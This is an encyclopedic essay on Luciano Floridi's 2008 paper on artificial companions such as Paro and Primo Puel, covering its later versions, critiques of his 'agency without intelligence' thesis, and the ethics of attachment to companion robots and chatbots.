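# Luciano Floridi's 2008 paper on artificial companions and the fourth revolution

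## What the 2008 paper says

*Artificial Intelligence's New Frontier* by Luciano Floridi (2008) is a five-page philosophical paper in the journal *Metaphilosophy* about artificial companions, which are robots, toys and programs that keep a person company and meet some of their everyday needs for information. When it was published, most of the companions on sale were toys. Floridi holds that companions succeed without being intelligent, and that they raise practical ethical questions. He also expects that living with them will make people more willing to accept a new account of what human beings are.

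Floridi, a philosopher from Rome, held the research chair in the philosophy of information at the University of Hertfordshire in 2008. The field studies what information is and what people do with it, as Floridi (2009) explains in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, and applies computing methods to older philosophical problems. In February 2008, at the Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet and Society Seminar* (2008), he forecast that the line between online and offline life would soon disappear, and the companions paper follows the same line of thought.

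The paper's abstract has two versions. In the open-access manuscript, Floridi begins by claiming that recent changes in how people create, process and use information "have brought about a fourth revolution", and ends by hoping for an ecological approach to reality. The journal's abstract for *Artificial Intelligence's New Frontier*, which he posted on his blog, opens more cautiously, presenting a fourth revolution as the best way to understand what is happening, and leaves out the ecological approach. Neither version mentions companions, though they take up most of the paper.

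### The four devices

Floridi gives four examples. Nabaztag was a 23-centimetre-tall Wi-Fi rabbit from the French company Violet. It read out weather forecasts, stock market reports and its owner's email, and signalled with lights and motorised ears. Paro, a robot baby harp seal for hospitals and nursing homes, had touch sensors under its fur and moved its tail and eyelids when someone stroked it. It could recognise people's names, according to Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly*, and it responded to speech with seal-like sounds.

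KASPAR came from Floridi's own university. In *KASPAR*, Dautenhahn, Nehaniv and colleagues (2009) describe a child-sized humanoid that they built in 2005 on a mannequin's body. They wanted to keep its price near that of a laptop. They gave it only a few facial expressions so that they could study how each one affected the people facing it, and they used it in play sessions with autistic children. Sometimes it ran by itself, and sometimes a person controlled it remotely.

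Primo Puel, a talking doll from the Japanese toymaker Bandai, was the commercial success among the four. It resembles a boy of five and asks its owner to hug and entertain it. Cullen's *Grandma, It's Just A Doll*, published in *Time*, reported that the doll cost $65, had 285 phrases and developed a "personality" that depended on how its owner treated it. Bandai had meant it for children, but women of 40 and over had bought 70 per cent of the 800,000 sold by then. One 47-year-old buyer owned sixteen and took them along when she travelled with her husband. Bandai marked the doll's fifth "birthday" by inviting owners to a shrine, in imitation of a ritual for real five-year-olds, according to Business Recorder's *As Japan goes grey, toymakers design dolls for the elderly* (2005). The Japan Times's *Toy makers cast their gaze on the future talking dolls for grannies* (2008) reported that new elderly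 customers were still buying the doll in the summer of 2008. Floridi puts total sales at more than a million since 2000, though the doll came out in November 1999.

Floridi describes this first generation as sociable, "informationally skilled" and capable of basic natural language processing. The description fits the four rather unevenly. Nabaztag was the only one that handled information in the ordinary sense. Paro had no words, and KASPAR's makers deliberately focused on gesture and left out spoken dialogue. The language skills were largely limited to a doll with a stock of phrases. Floridi expected later generations to act on their own initiative towards goals and to learn from their users. He thought the technology was already largely available, and that the open question was when companions would become ordinary goods.

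### The intelligence of a toaster

The paper opens with Beatrice's question about Benedick in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*: "Who is his companion now?" Floridi remarks that the answer today could easily be an artificial agent.

He then explains why companions have succeeded by calling them "the social equivalent of Deep Blue", the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They can manage their interactive tasks "even if they have the intelligence of a toaster". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned, and one can explain its victory without supposing that it understood chess. Floridi suggests that companionship may work the same way, so that a doll can keep someone company if it produces the right responses at the right moments, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

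Floridi adds that companions did not have to wait for a breakthrough in "Good Old-Fashioned AI", a common nickname for the early programme of building intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. Deep Blue itself ran on search and explicit rules, so the contrast works only if the nickname refers to the programme's ambition to build a thinking machine, not to its techniques. Floridi doesn't address this. He makes the whole claim in one sentence, without defining intelligence or giving any argument beyond the chess comparison.

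The lack of intelligence is also why Floridi thinks companions matter to philosophy. They are "neither Asimov's robots nor Hal's children", meaning the law-abiding robots of Isaac Asimov's stories and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Unlike those machines, which belong to thought experiments, a doll with a million owners raises questions that need answers now, some of them involving a lot of money. Americans spent an estimated $40.8 billion on their pets in 2007, and Floridi thinks that a population of helpful and likeable companions "may change this dramatically".

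Floridi agrees with the common claim that companions would sell because they could help the elderly cheaply, but he thinks designers may have the wrong elderly in mind. Future pensioners will have grown up with computers. He cites American games industry figures showing that 67 per cent of heads of households played computer or video games, and that the average player was 33 and had been playing for twelve years. A person aged 33 in 2008 will reach 65 around 2040. They will know what a program is but may still need help using one, much as a lifelong reader comes to need glasses. Floridi therefore thinks designers should plan for "the digitally impaired" and worry less about people who never learned to use a computer. For these owners, a companion would be a personal assistant that acts as an interface to the rest of the digital world.

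### Three roles, and a question for each

An assistant of this kind has particular jobs to do, so Floridi infers that companions will specialise, as other technologies have. He foresees three roles.

As social partners, companions will meet the desire for emotional bonds and play, much as pets do, and will compete with television for people's attention. Floridi asks whether it is wrong to let people befriend them. He considers one possible objection, that a companion is not alive. Descartes, the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, all regarded animals as living machines. Anyone who agrees with them, and who sees no harm in being fond of a dog, cannot object to a robot dog merely because it is a machine. This argument will not persuade a reader who believes that the dog feels something and the robot does not. Floridi says only that "Perhaps there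 is nothing wrong with pet-like ACs" (artificial companions), and he grants that the question bears on what kind of persons we would like to be.

Floridi's evidence that such attachments are harmless comes from Neopets, a website where people look after imaginary animals. In January 2008 it had more than 220 million pets and more than 150 million owners, and he writes that nobody had yet raised a moral objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that a talking doll is harmless when a lonely person treats it as a child, because looking after a cartoon animal on a web page demands little of anyone.

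Floridi says that companions, as service providers, will help with communication, entertainment, education, training, health and safety. Like avatars, they will also be a means of reaching other people. He worries that if only some people can get a companion, the gap between those who benefit from digital technology and those who don't may widen. He points to the United Kingdom's Motability Scheme, through which disabled people can hire or buy powered wheelchairs and scooters at affordable prices, and hopes for something similar for companions. A year earlier, he had asked whether people with relevant disabilities should have a right to a companion.

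Floridi says companions will be "memory stewards" that record and manage the information of their owners' lives, a phrase he credits to a 2006 review of digital memory by Kieron O'Hara and colleagues. Storage was growing fast, and an industry forecast had the world's digital data rising from 161 exabytes in 2006 to 988 in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Floridi thinks a companion will be able to record a whole life within decades. He adds that some application might use such a record to simulate the owner after death well enough to make her "e-mmortal".

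The only chatbot in the paper is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It kept a conversation going by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions. Floridi says, without giving a source, that an advanced, customised ELIZA could already fool many people in the online world Second Life.

Floridi's longest list of questions in the paper concerns memory stewards. Owners will have to decide what to erase, rather than what to keep as they once did. Someone will also have to decide who may see or edit the record, and what should happen to a companion that outlives its owner. Floridi is also concerned about forgiveness, which depends partly on forgetting. He mentions societies after dictatorship or apartheid, where a complete record of the past might upset a hard-won balance.

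### The step to the fourth revolution

Floridi then moves from these trends to humanity's place in the universe. He describes three earlier revolutions that each took away some of our special standing. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we are not set apart from the other animals, and Freud that our minds are far from transparent to us. Floridi credits the fourth revolution to Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. He writes that we are "slowly accepting the idea that we might be informational organisms among many agents", and perhaps not so different from clever artefacts.

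Floridi uses two of his own terms to make the argument. An *inforg* is an informational organism, and he considers human beings to be inforgs. In a 2007 paper he had distinguished inforgs from cyborgs, who are people with machine parts, because a person can be an inforg without any device in their body. The *infosphere* is the environment that inforgs share with artificial agents. He describes it as "ultimately made of information", so it includes more than the internet. In his view, the information revolution changes how we understand ourselves, and would do so even if it added nothing to our powers.

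Floridi describes the link between artificial companions and the fourth revolution in three ways. Early in the paper, the ethical challenges of companions "usher in" the revolution. Later, companions are part of it. He then makes a more modest and more testable claim, that once companions are ordinary goods, people will accept the new view of themselves "with much less reluctance". In this last version, companions lower resistance to an idea that has other sources. Floridi gives no evidence for this prediction. He also does more to assert than to argue that the fourth revolution deserves its place beside Darwin's.

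Floridi ends the paper by calling for an ecological approach to the infosphere that treats "as authentic and genuine all forms of existence and behaviour", including synthetic ones. Environmental thinking usually favours living things and untouched nature. He doesn't say what his approach would require when the good of a person conflicts with the good of an artefact, and he refers to an earlier paper of his on information ethics for the underlying theory. He then returns to Beatrice, who would not have understood "an artificial companion" as an answer to her question. He says future generations will, and that it is up to us to make the transition "as ethically smooth as possible".

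### The versions of 2007 and 2011

Much of the 2008 paper had appeared before. Floridi published an earlier version, *Artificial Companions and their Philosophical Challenges* (2007), in the online journal *e-mentor*, and a book chapter has the same title. He reused the passage on companions in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), an editorial for a special issue on robots.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2011 |
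|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance | refrigerator | toaster | toaster |
| Comparison | Deep Blue | Deep Blue | Deep Blue and Watson |
| Breakthrough that companions did without | Good Old Fashioned AI | Good Old-Fashioned AI | "productive, cognitive AI" |
| US spending on pets | $40.8 billion (2007) | $40.8 billion (2007) | $50.84 billion (2011) |
| Human beings | informational entities and agents | inforgs | inforgs |
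| Fourth revolution credited to | nobody | Turing | Turing |

The 2007 version is more of a list of puzzles. Floridi asks what makes something a companion. An old person's goldfish hardly qualifies if what counts is interaction, but an old Barbie might if what counts is the feeling an object can inspire. He also asks who keeps the companion after a divorce. He compares unease about robot pets to unease about recreational drugs, since people struggle to say exactly what is wrong with either, and he suspects that their answers depend on what they think an authentic human life is. Most of this is missing from the 2008 paper, although the goldfish and Barbie examples return in 2011. Spending on pets had risen by about a quarter in four years, and Floridi repeated his remark that companions could change it dramatically.

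A more important difference is how widely Floridi applies the toaster comparison. In 2008 he applies it to simple companions, and the most advanced conversational program in the paper is a customised ELIZA. He makes no general claim there that AI systems lack intelligence or can do without it. By 2011 he does make that claim, and he divides AI research into two branches. The engineering branch reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour and has been "astoundingly successful", while the cognitive branch tries to produce intelligence itself and has been "a dismal disappointment". In his view, Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, shows only that artefacts "can be smart without being intelligent". The dolls and the robot seal are now one example of a thesis about the whole field, which he later named agency without intelligence.

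## Does a companion need to be intelligent?

Floridi had already published part of the argument behind his toaster remark in 2004, and he developed the rest over the next two decades. He eventually extended it to AI in general, arguing that a machine can act successfully, and even improve, without understanding anything.

### How something mindless can act

The argument starts from the definition of an agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), where Floridi and Sanders wanted to say when a program can do good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind. They call a system an agent if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can also change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it passes from one state to another (adaptability). The definition does not require free will, feelings or intentions.

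Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The owner of Bandai's talking doll sees it respond to her and change with the way she treats it, so at that level it arguably counts as an agent. An engineer who reads its program may see only a stock of phrases and a fixed rule for choosing among them, and at that level the doll does not adapt. Floridi and Sanders accept that agenthood is relative in this way. They also accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents on the same terms, because they separate whether an agent does evil from whether it is responsible.

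In the 2011 editorial, Floridi argues that a machine without understanding can cope with a messy world because we have been rearranging the world to suit it. Roboticists use "envelope" for the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, while in a factory people build one around the robots. Floridi thinks this "enveloping" has spread to the rest of our surroundings. He writes that if driverless vehicles get about more easily, it is because their surroundings have come to suit machines of limited ability. He also warns that people may have to adjust themselves to whatever makes the technology work.

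Floridi's 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, develops the idea by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess create every possible move, while the rules of football only restrict what people can do with a ball. Floridi expects AI to do best where designers can make an activity more like chess. They can then replace a difficult task, which takes skill, with a complex one, which takes a lot of computing. Massimo Durante discusses the comparison in a Syndicate symposium on the book.

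Companionship is much more like football. Nobody redesigns a home to suit a talking doll, and conversation has few rules that fix the next move. Enveloping therefore explains the dishwasher better than the doll, and it would not have led anyone to expect ChatGPT. In *Transforming Agency*, two of Floridi's critics, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), suggest that so much of life now passes through text online that the internet does for language programs what the assembly line did for factory automation. If so, enveloping may help explain ChatGPT after all.

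The main example in Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) is ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Floridi argues that such models process the form of texts, not their meaning, but their output is often indistinguishable from a person's. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," he concludes. He contrasts ChatGPT with a sea wave, which affects the world but cannot learn to improve its effect. Until then, people had found that ability to learn only in natural agents, or in the gods and spirits they believed in. He thinks the nickname "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that repeat text without understanding it, is only partly right, because the models recombine what they have taken in. He compares them to lazy Oxford students who assemble an essay by taking a little from each of a dozen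 references.

Floridi's clearest illustrations come from a 2025 conversation in Public Seminar. A visitor who finds clean dishes in Floridi's kitchen cannot tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them, and has no reason to think the two work in the same way. Floridi then imagines a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person sees sky, figures and books. On the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine matches them only by shape. Anyone watching from the front would almost inevitably believe that the machine understood the picture.

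Floridi now thinks "artificial agency" would be a more accurate name for the field, and his forthcoming book is titled *Artificial Agency*. In a 2025 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, he uses the term "multiple realisability of agency" for the idea that very different kinds of thing can be agents.

The jigsaw shows that a system can produce a perfect result without seeing the picture, but it doesn't show that language models work this way, because Floridi stipulates that the pieces are white. A model trained on an enormous number of descriptions of the world might form something like a picture of it. Barandiaran and Almendros, who don't hold this view themselves, present it as the natural one for anyone who thinks that a mind is a system for processing information, and they cite research in its favour. Whether language models lack such a picture is therefore something to investigate.

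### Is it really without intelligence?

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig take almost the opposite view. They argue that people will look back on models like the one behind ChatGPT as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence. These models handle many topics, tasks and languages, and some also process images and sound.

Floridi can reply that all this is only more clean dishes, but that reply works only if "intelligence" means understanding, which he can't take for granted. In the Public Seminar conversation, he says that the word has no single definition and that he has counted more than twenty kinds of intelligence. Striano notes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition. Someone who uses the word to mean skill at solving problems could accept everything Floridi says about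 the mechanism and still call ChatGPT intelligent. Floridi therefore needs to defend the narrower claim that the models understand nothing.

Another objection grants Floridi this point and starts from his own advice that users of ChatGPT should learn to prompt it, check the result and correct it. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argued that if a program produces a meaningful text only when a thinking person prompts and corrects it, then the person and the program produce the text together. On this view, the agent is the pair, which includes an intelligent member, so Floridi has not separated agency from intelligence.

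This describes life with a talking doll quite well, since the owner supplies nearly all the meaning in their exchanges. But it barely weakens the claim about companions. van Lier agrees that the program generates its text without understanding, so a companion can still have the intelligence of a toaster if its owner is intelligent. Her argument is also dated. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) examines AI agents that deal with one another without a human in between, and the crimes that might result. He explicitly does not claim that they are more intelligent than people. His argument requires only that they have the autonomy to act, which is very close to Floridi's position.

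### Is it really agency?

Other critics accept "without intelligence" but object to "agency". Wong (2025) complains that Floridi, like many others, assumes that artificial systems can act and never asks how. Van Lier thinks Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to be useful. She quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and admit that by this definition a man is no different from an earthquake. She requires at least that some things be "up to" an agent. The earthquake example is a fair objection to that definition, but a much weaker one to the three conditions, since an earthquake does not revise its own rules. Floridi makes the same distinction with his example of a sea wave.

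Figà-Talamanca explains in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that about three fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and that a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle determines where it will bend. It responds to what it touches, moves without instructions from the brain, and stores patterns of movement that the animal has probably learned. This makes it interactive, autonomous and adaptable, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. Figà-Talamanca's explanation is that we can make sense of its movements only by looking at the whole animal. If a severed tentacle made the same movement, we could not say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. He thinks the same holds for AI systems, whose behaviour counts as driving or recommending only because of what their users want.

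He considers the reply that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He answers that each sailor's actions are recognisably intentional even in isolation, while the movements of a compass are not. He thinks that if the defender then calls artificial agents a special kind of agent, they should have their own name. He suggests "responsive and contested scaffolds", where scaffolds are parts of the environment that people use to help them think and act.

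Floridi could also accept that the tentacle is an agent. Under the 2004 definition, whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one looks, and a single limb may well be an agent at its own level. This is consistent, but we learn less from hearing that a companion is an agent when more things qualify.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) places Floridi among the permissive theorists, who start from behaviour, and puts at the other end the enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things. Barandiaran and Almendros give the enactivist case in detail. Their model agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, and they use it to explain three conditions of their own:

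- **Individuality.** An agent produces and maintains itself, as the bacterium does when its metabolism builds its membrane. ChatGPT depends on people and hardware for its existence.
- **Normativity.** An agent's own constitution makes some things good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down. ChatGPT has nothing at stake, and its engineers decide what counts as an error.
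- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of what it does. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, although engineers can add memory, planning and tools that let a model partly steer itself.

They conclude the opposite of Floridi, that such models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency". They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", whose intelligence is collective because it comes from the people who wrote the training texts.

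By this standard, no companion on the market has ever been an agent, and one would have to be close to alive to qualify. But Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that language models with the right additions may already be autonomous agents, if the term only means an automatic system that performs a range of tasks efficiently. Much of the dispute with Floridi is therefore about what "agent" should mean. The practical worry is that calling a product an agent assigns it responsibility that belongs to the people behind it. The 2004 paper partly answers this worry, since it allows that an artificial agent can do evil without being responsible for it.

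### The record since 2008

Floridi also predicted, in effect, that companions would become ordinary goods without a breakthrough in AI. The early manufacturers struggled. Violet, which made the Nabaztag rabbit, went bankrupt in 2009, and the rabbits stopped working in 2011 when the product's new owner closed the servers. Sony discontinued its robot dog, Aibo, in 2006, but released a new one in 2018. Jibo, a talking robot for the home, went on sale in 2017 and lost its servers in 2019. None of this is good evidence that companions need intelligence, since a robot that relies on a company's servers stops working when they close, however intelligent it is.

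Floridi was right that artificial companions could reach a mass market, and they did so without large language models, years before ChatGPT. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed to form emotional bonds with its users, in 2014. By 2018 its developers counted 660 million users, though many may have tried it only once.

Floridi suggested that artificial companions might dramatically change how much Americans spend on pets, but they have not done so. The American Pet Products Association put spending at about $152 billion for 2024, three times the 2011 figure without adjusting for inflation. People who like artificial companions may not have wanted pets anyway, or they may have both.

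Conversation with machines has changed far more. At the 2008 Loebner contest, an annual version of Turing's imitation game in which judges try to tell programs from people, the winning program, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges. Floridi, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli assessed that contest in a paper whose title describes the game as "Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges". As late as 2023, Floridi wrote "Forget passing the Turing Test" after listing errors made by the new language models. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was told to play a particular character, and in 36 per cent when it was not. They chose ELIZA, by then about sixty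 years old, in 23 per cent of its games.

Floridi's list of errors has dated as well. He reported that the models sometimes missed trivial inferences, struggled with simple arithmetic and made up answers and references. He had asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and called its answer "kindly idiotic", though he noted that it had since stopped making this mistake. Models still make things up, but in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859, was proved with AI. Nobody can now point to weakness in logic or arithmetic as a general sign that these systems don't understand.

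### Could any result count against him?

Floridi would probably reply as he did to IBM's victory at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In Public Seminar he says that a matching result reveals "nothing, and I mean nothing" about the process behind it. By that reasoning, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would reveal no more about how it was produced than clean dishes reveal about how they were washed.

But Floridi doesn't treat failures the same way. He offered the question about Laura as a good illustration of a mechanism "understanding nothing" of the content it handles, and in the 2025 conversation he still recommended pointing to AI's difficulty with simple tasks to make fun of grand predictions. If a wrong answer is evidence that understanding is missing, a right answer must be at least some evidence that it is present. Suppose a system with understanding would get Laura's name right 99 times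 in 100, and one without it 60 times in 100. A wrong answer then divides the odds of understanding by 40, while a right answer multiplies them by 1.65. So Floridi is correct that failures can be far more revealing than successes, but successes are still some evidence of understanding.

Floridi could avoid this objection by saying that a machine without understanding was always just as likely to succeed, given enough data and computing power. But he himself says that in our age we have discovered how much syntax can do "where we thought only semantics could produce what we want". He would therefore be revising the earlier view after the event, and he could do so again after every new success.

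Testing a thesis about process requires evidence about that process. For a language model, this means studying whether its internal states keep track of the things its words refer to. Even that might not change Floridi's mind. By semantics in the strong sense he means making sense of the world and giving it a narrative, and he thinks this requires a certain detachment from the world that computers lack. He has not said what a machine would have to do or contain to show that it had this detachment, so it is hard to see how an experiment could count against his view. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, Floridi suggests that we stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agent it is. This is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the title, which takes a side in that debate.

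The original claim that a companion need not be intelligent is much safer, because it concerns what companionship requires, not whether today's models are intelligent. A doll with 285 phrases kept many of its owners company, and no discovery about language models will change that. The doll is enough for an owner who wants something to hug and talk to, but one who wants to be understood needs a companion that can understand her. If Floridi is right about the machines, they will not give her that, however well they talk.

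## Is it harmful to befriend an artificial companion?

In 2007 Floridi asked whether there was something "morally wrong, or mildly disturbing, or perhaps just sad" in letting people form social relations with pet-like companions. In 2008 he asked only whether it might be wrong. He based his reassuring answer on Descartes's idea that animals are machines too, and on the remark that nobody had yet raised a moral objection to Neopets' virtual pets.

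People had already raised several concerns about Neopets. *The Neopets Addiction* (Kushner, 2005), an article in *Wired*, reported that four in five of the site's members were under 18 and half a million were under eight. The site made money by building brands into its games, so children searched for lost McNuggets and earned points by watching cereal commercials. Susan Linn, of a children's media centre, asked what "moral, ethical, or social justification" there could be for this. After parents' groups complained about gambling, the company limited its roulette, blackjack and slot machines to players of 13 and over.

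None of these critics objected to a child being fond of a cartoon dragon, so Floridi could reply that their complaint was about something else. But the fondness was part of the business. Adam Powell, one of the site's two founders, told Kushner that virtual pets had seemed a good idea "because people would get attached and keep coming back". The attachment brought children back to the advertisements. Neopets is therefore a poor example of harmless affection, because it shows how a company can make money from affection, which the 2008 paper does not discuss.

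### Loving the wrong thing

Six years before Floridi's paper, the philosopher Sparrow (2002) raised a more basic objection to robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs*. He was responding to Aibo, the robot dog that Sony promoted as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow cites Floridi's work with Sanders on artificial agents, but Floridi does not cite him.

Sparrow grants that people may come to love a robot dog, and that stroking one might relax them as stroking a real dog does. He denies that this improves their lives. In his view, a robot cannot be a companion as a dog can, because it has no experiences for its owner to share. He thinks an owner could love the robot as people love dogs only if she believed it loved her back. Since she presumably knows it is a machine, he infers that she holds this false belief subconsciously. He argues that we have a duty to ourselves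 to see the world accurately, but he calls it a weak duty and thinks an owner who fails in it is more foolish than unethical. He judges manufacturers more harshly, and thinks they do wrong if they intend or can foresee such attachments.

He supports this with a thought experiment in which we connect our grandparents, bedridden in a drab nursing home, to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to balls and skiing downhill. They would be delighted, and might choose to stay connected even after learning the truth. Sparrow thinks few people would accept the machine as a response to the grandparents' loneliness.

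Floridi's argument from Descartes does not work against Sparrow, who rejects its premise. The two disagree largely about dogs, which Sparrow thinks plainly have emotions. He thinks anyone who doubts this on philosophical grounds should have the same doubts about other people. He does not object to artificiality itself, and says there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending a robot that had a real personality.

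The weakest step is inferring a hidden false belief. People cry over characters in novels without believing, at any level, that the characters exist. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, discusses Sparrow's charge in light of this comparison. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, provide some evidence from people in close relationships with chatbots such as ChatGPT. They studied 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, and found very different views about whether the companions had a self. When the researchers showed the survey to community moderators, the questions about how human a companion seemed raised concerns about implying that AI was conscious, and the researchers removed them from the versions for two communities.

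This would be surprising if the attachment rested on a simple mistake. People can apparently be devoted to a chatbot while knowing roughly what it is, though the sample is small and self-selected, and people may be more careful in public than in private. Sparrow could still argue that a chatbot is the wrong object for devotion, but not that the devotion proves a delusion.

Other critics of deception focus more on its consequences. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) worry about robots whose appearance leads people to trust them too much, or to use them to care for vulnerable people when the robots are not fit for it. On this view, whether a particular companion does harm is an empirical question.

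### Pretended empathy

The best-known critic of artificial companions is Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relations with computers since the 1970s. She spoke at an Oxford forum on the subject in October 2007. In *Digital Companions*, Dutton (2007) found it difficult to imagine anyone without a strong view on her topics. Three months later, Floridi gave a count of Neopets and found no objections to companions.

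Turkle's central example is Miriam, an elderly woman living alone in a care facility, and Paro, the robot seal. Miriam was depressed after a difficult exchange with her son. She decided that the robot was sad too, stroked it and told it that life was hard. It turned its head and purred. In a passage quoted in Cambridge Papers' *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships* (2020), Turkle accepts that this comforted Miriam, but says that "the robot understood nothing" and that Miriam was alone.

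Turkle worries less about Miriam's beliefs than about what people will learn to settle for. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she writes that people increasingly behave as though they no longer care whether an emotion is authentic. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (2018), she recalls a 16-year-old girl who liked the idea of a computer companion because she had found people so disappointing. Turkle now uses the term "artificial intimacy" for chatbots that perform empathy without having any.

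The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz defend chatbots' performance of empathy in their 2024 paper *In Praise of Empathic AI*. They point out that human empathy is tiring, and that people give it more readily to those who resemble them. A chatbot can express concern to anyone at any hour, and people often rate its replies as more caring than a person's. They don't claim that the chatbot feels anything. Their case depends on what the recipient gains from the exchange, whereas Turkle thinks the recipient loses by it.

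Bloom is more cautious in a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*. He thinks it would be cruel to deny a companion to someone old and isolated who has no realistic prospect of human company. But he compares loneliness to hunger or pain, because it is unpleasant but useful: it gets us to seek people out and treat them better. A teenager who can relieve it with a chatbot may never learn to do these things. So Bloom and Turkle would probably agree about the 16-year-old girl but disagree about Miriam.

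### The time a companion takes

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has a similar worry that does not rely on deception or authenticity. Her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) came out of the same Oxford forum and appeared in the same book as the reprint of Floridi's 2007 essay. By "slaves" she means "servants you own". She argues that having servants is good if it dehumanises nobody, and that a robot can serve without being a person. She also thinks it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she adds that we will own whatever we manufacture, so we should not manufacture anything to which we would owe moral concern.

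Bryson measures the harm of a companion by the time and money its owner spends on it, and by what the owner would otherwise have done with them. People have a limited capacity for social relationships, and Bryson suspects that radio, television and computer games have been using it up. A robot is especially tempting because it is less risky than a person: its owner can switch it off at bedtime and delete its memory of anything stupid the owner did. Bryson accepts that some isolated people may benefit overall from the attachment. Her position is therefore much more flexible than her title, and it implies that the same companion could be good for a widow who sees nobody and bad for a student who has stopped going out.

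Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, replies that a robot might be both a tool and something with which a person has a reciprocal emotional bond, and that we will miss the questions this raises if we insist that it is only a tool. The servant metaphor also brings back Floridi's question about what kind of persons we would like to be, since giving orders to something that talks might affect the person who gives them. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, discuss two such arguments for treating chatbots considerately, one about cultivating good moral habits and the other about the character our behaviour expresses. Willett (2002), in *Robot dogs and the people who love them*, reports a related worry among researchers that a child who grew up with a robot instead of an animal might not develop a sense of moral responsibility.

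### When the companion changes

Another question is whether "companion" is the right word. In *Conditions for Companionhood* (2010), the computational linguist Stephen Pulman tried to list the conditions that anything, real or virtual, must meet to count as a companion in the everyday sense. One condition was a consistent personality. Wilks disagreed in *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?* (2010). He thought an owner might prefer several personalities sharing one memory, such as a harsh one for the gym, and might like some control over which one appeared.

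Later events suggest that Pulman identified something that matters to owners. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a popular companion chatbot, restricted erotic role play and changed the underlying language model. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) recount in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that many users were reportedly devastated, and that one compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized". Lee and colleagues began their study after a similar backlash in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Their participants found such changes by companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. These cases don't undermine Wilks's example, because the owner in it chooses which personality she gets, whereas Replika's users did not choose the change.

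Bandai could not alter a talking doll after selling it, whereas a chatbot's developer remains a third party to every conversation. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want developers to be clear about how long a companion will last and to accept a duty of care towards people who become attached to it. Three of the four had earlier proposed that such a relationship should benefit the user, respect her autonomy, show appropriate care and support her long-term flourishing.

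### What the trials found

Sharkey describes a twelve-week controlled trial of Paro, a robot seal, that Hayley Robinson and colleagues ran with 40 residents of a care home in Auckland. Residents who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who had the usual bus trips, bingo or crafts. They touched Paro and talked to it more than they did the home's living dog, and they also talked more to each other when Paro was there. This last result counts against the fear that robots will reduce human contact, which Sharkey lists among the main objections to Paro, along with deception and infantilisation. But the trial was small, and a group activity with any interesting object might have had the same effect.

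Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some had Paro for fifteen minutes three times a week for ten weeks, some had a switched-off Paro, and the rest had their usual care. The working robot improved mood and agitation somewhat compared with usual care, although scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ. It did better than the switched-off version only in holding people's attention. Much of the comfort apparently came from having something soft to hold. This supports Floridi's remark about the toaster and goes further, since the switched-off seal had no intelligence at all.

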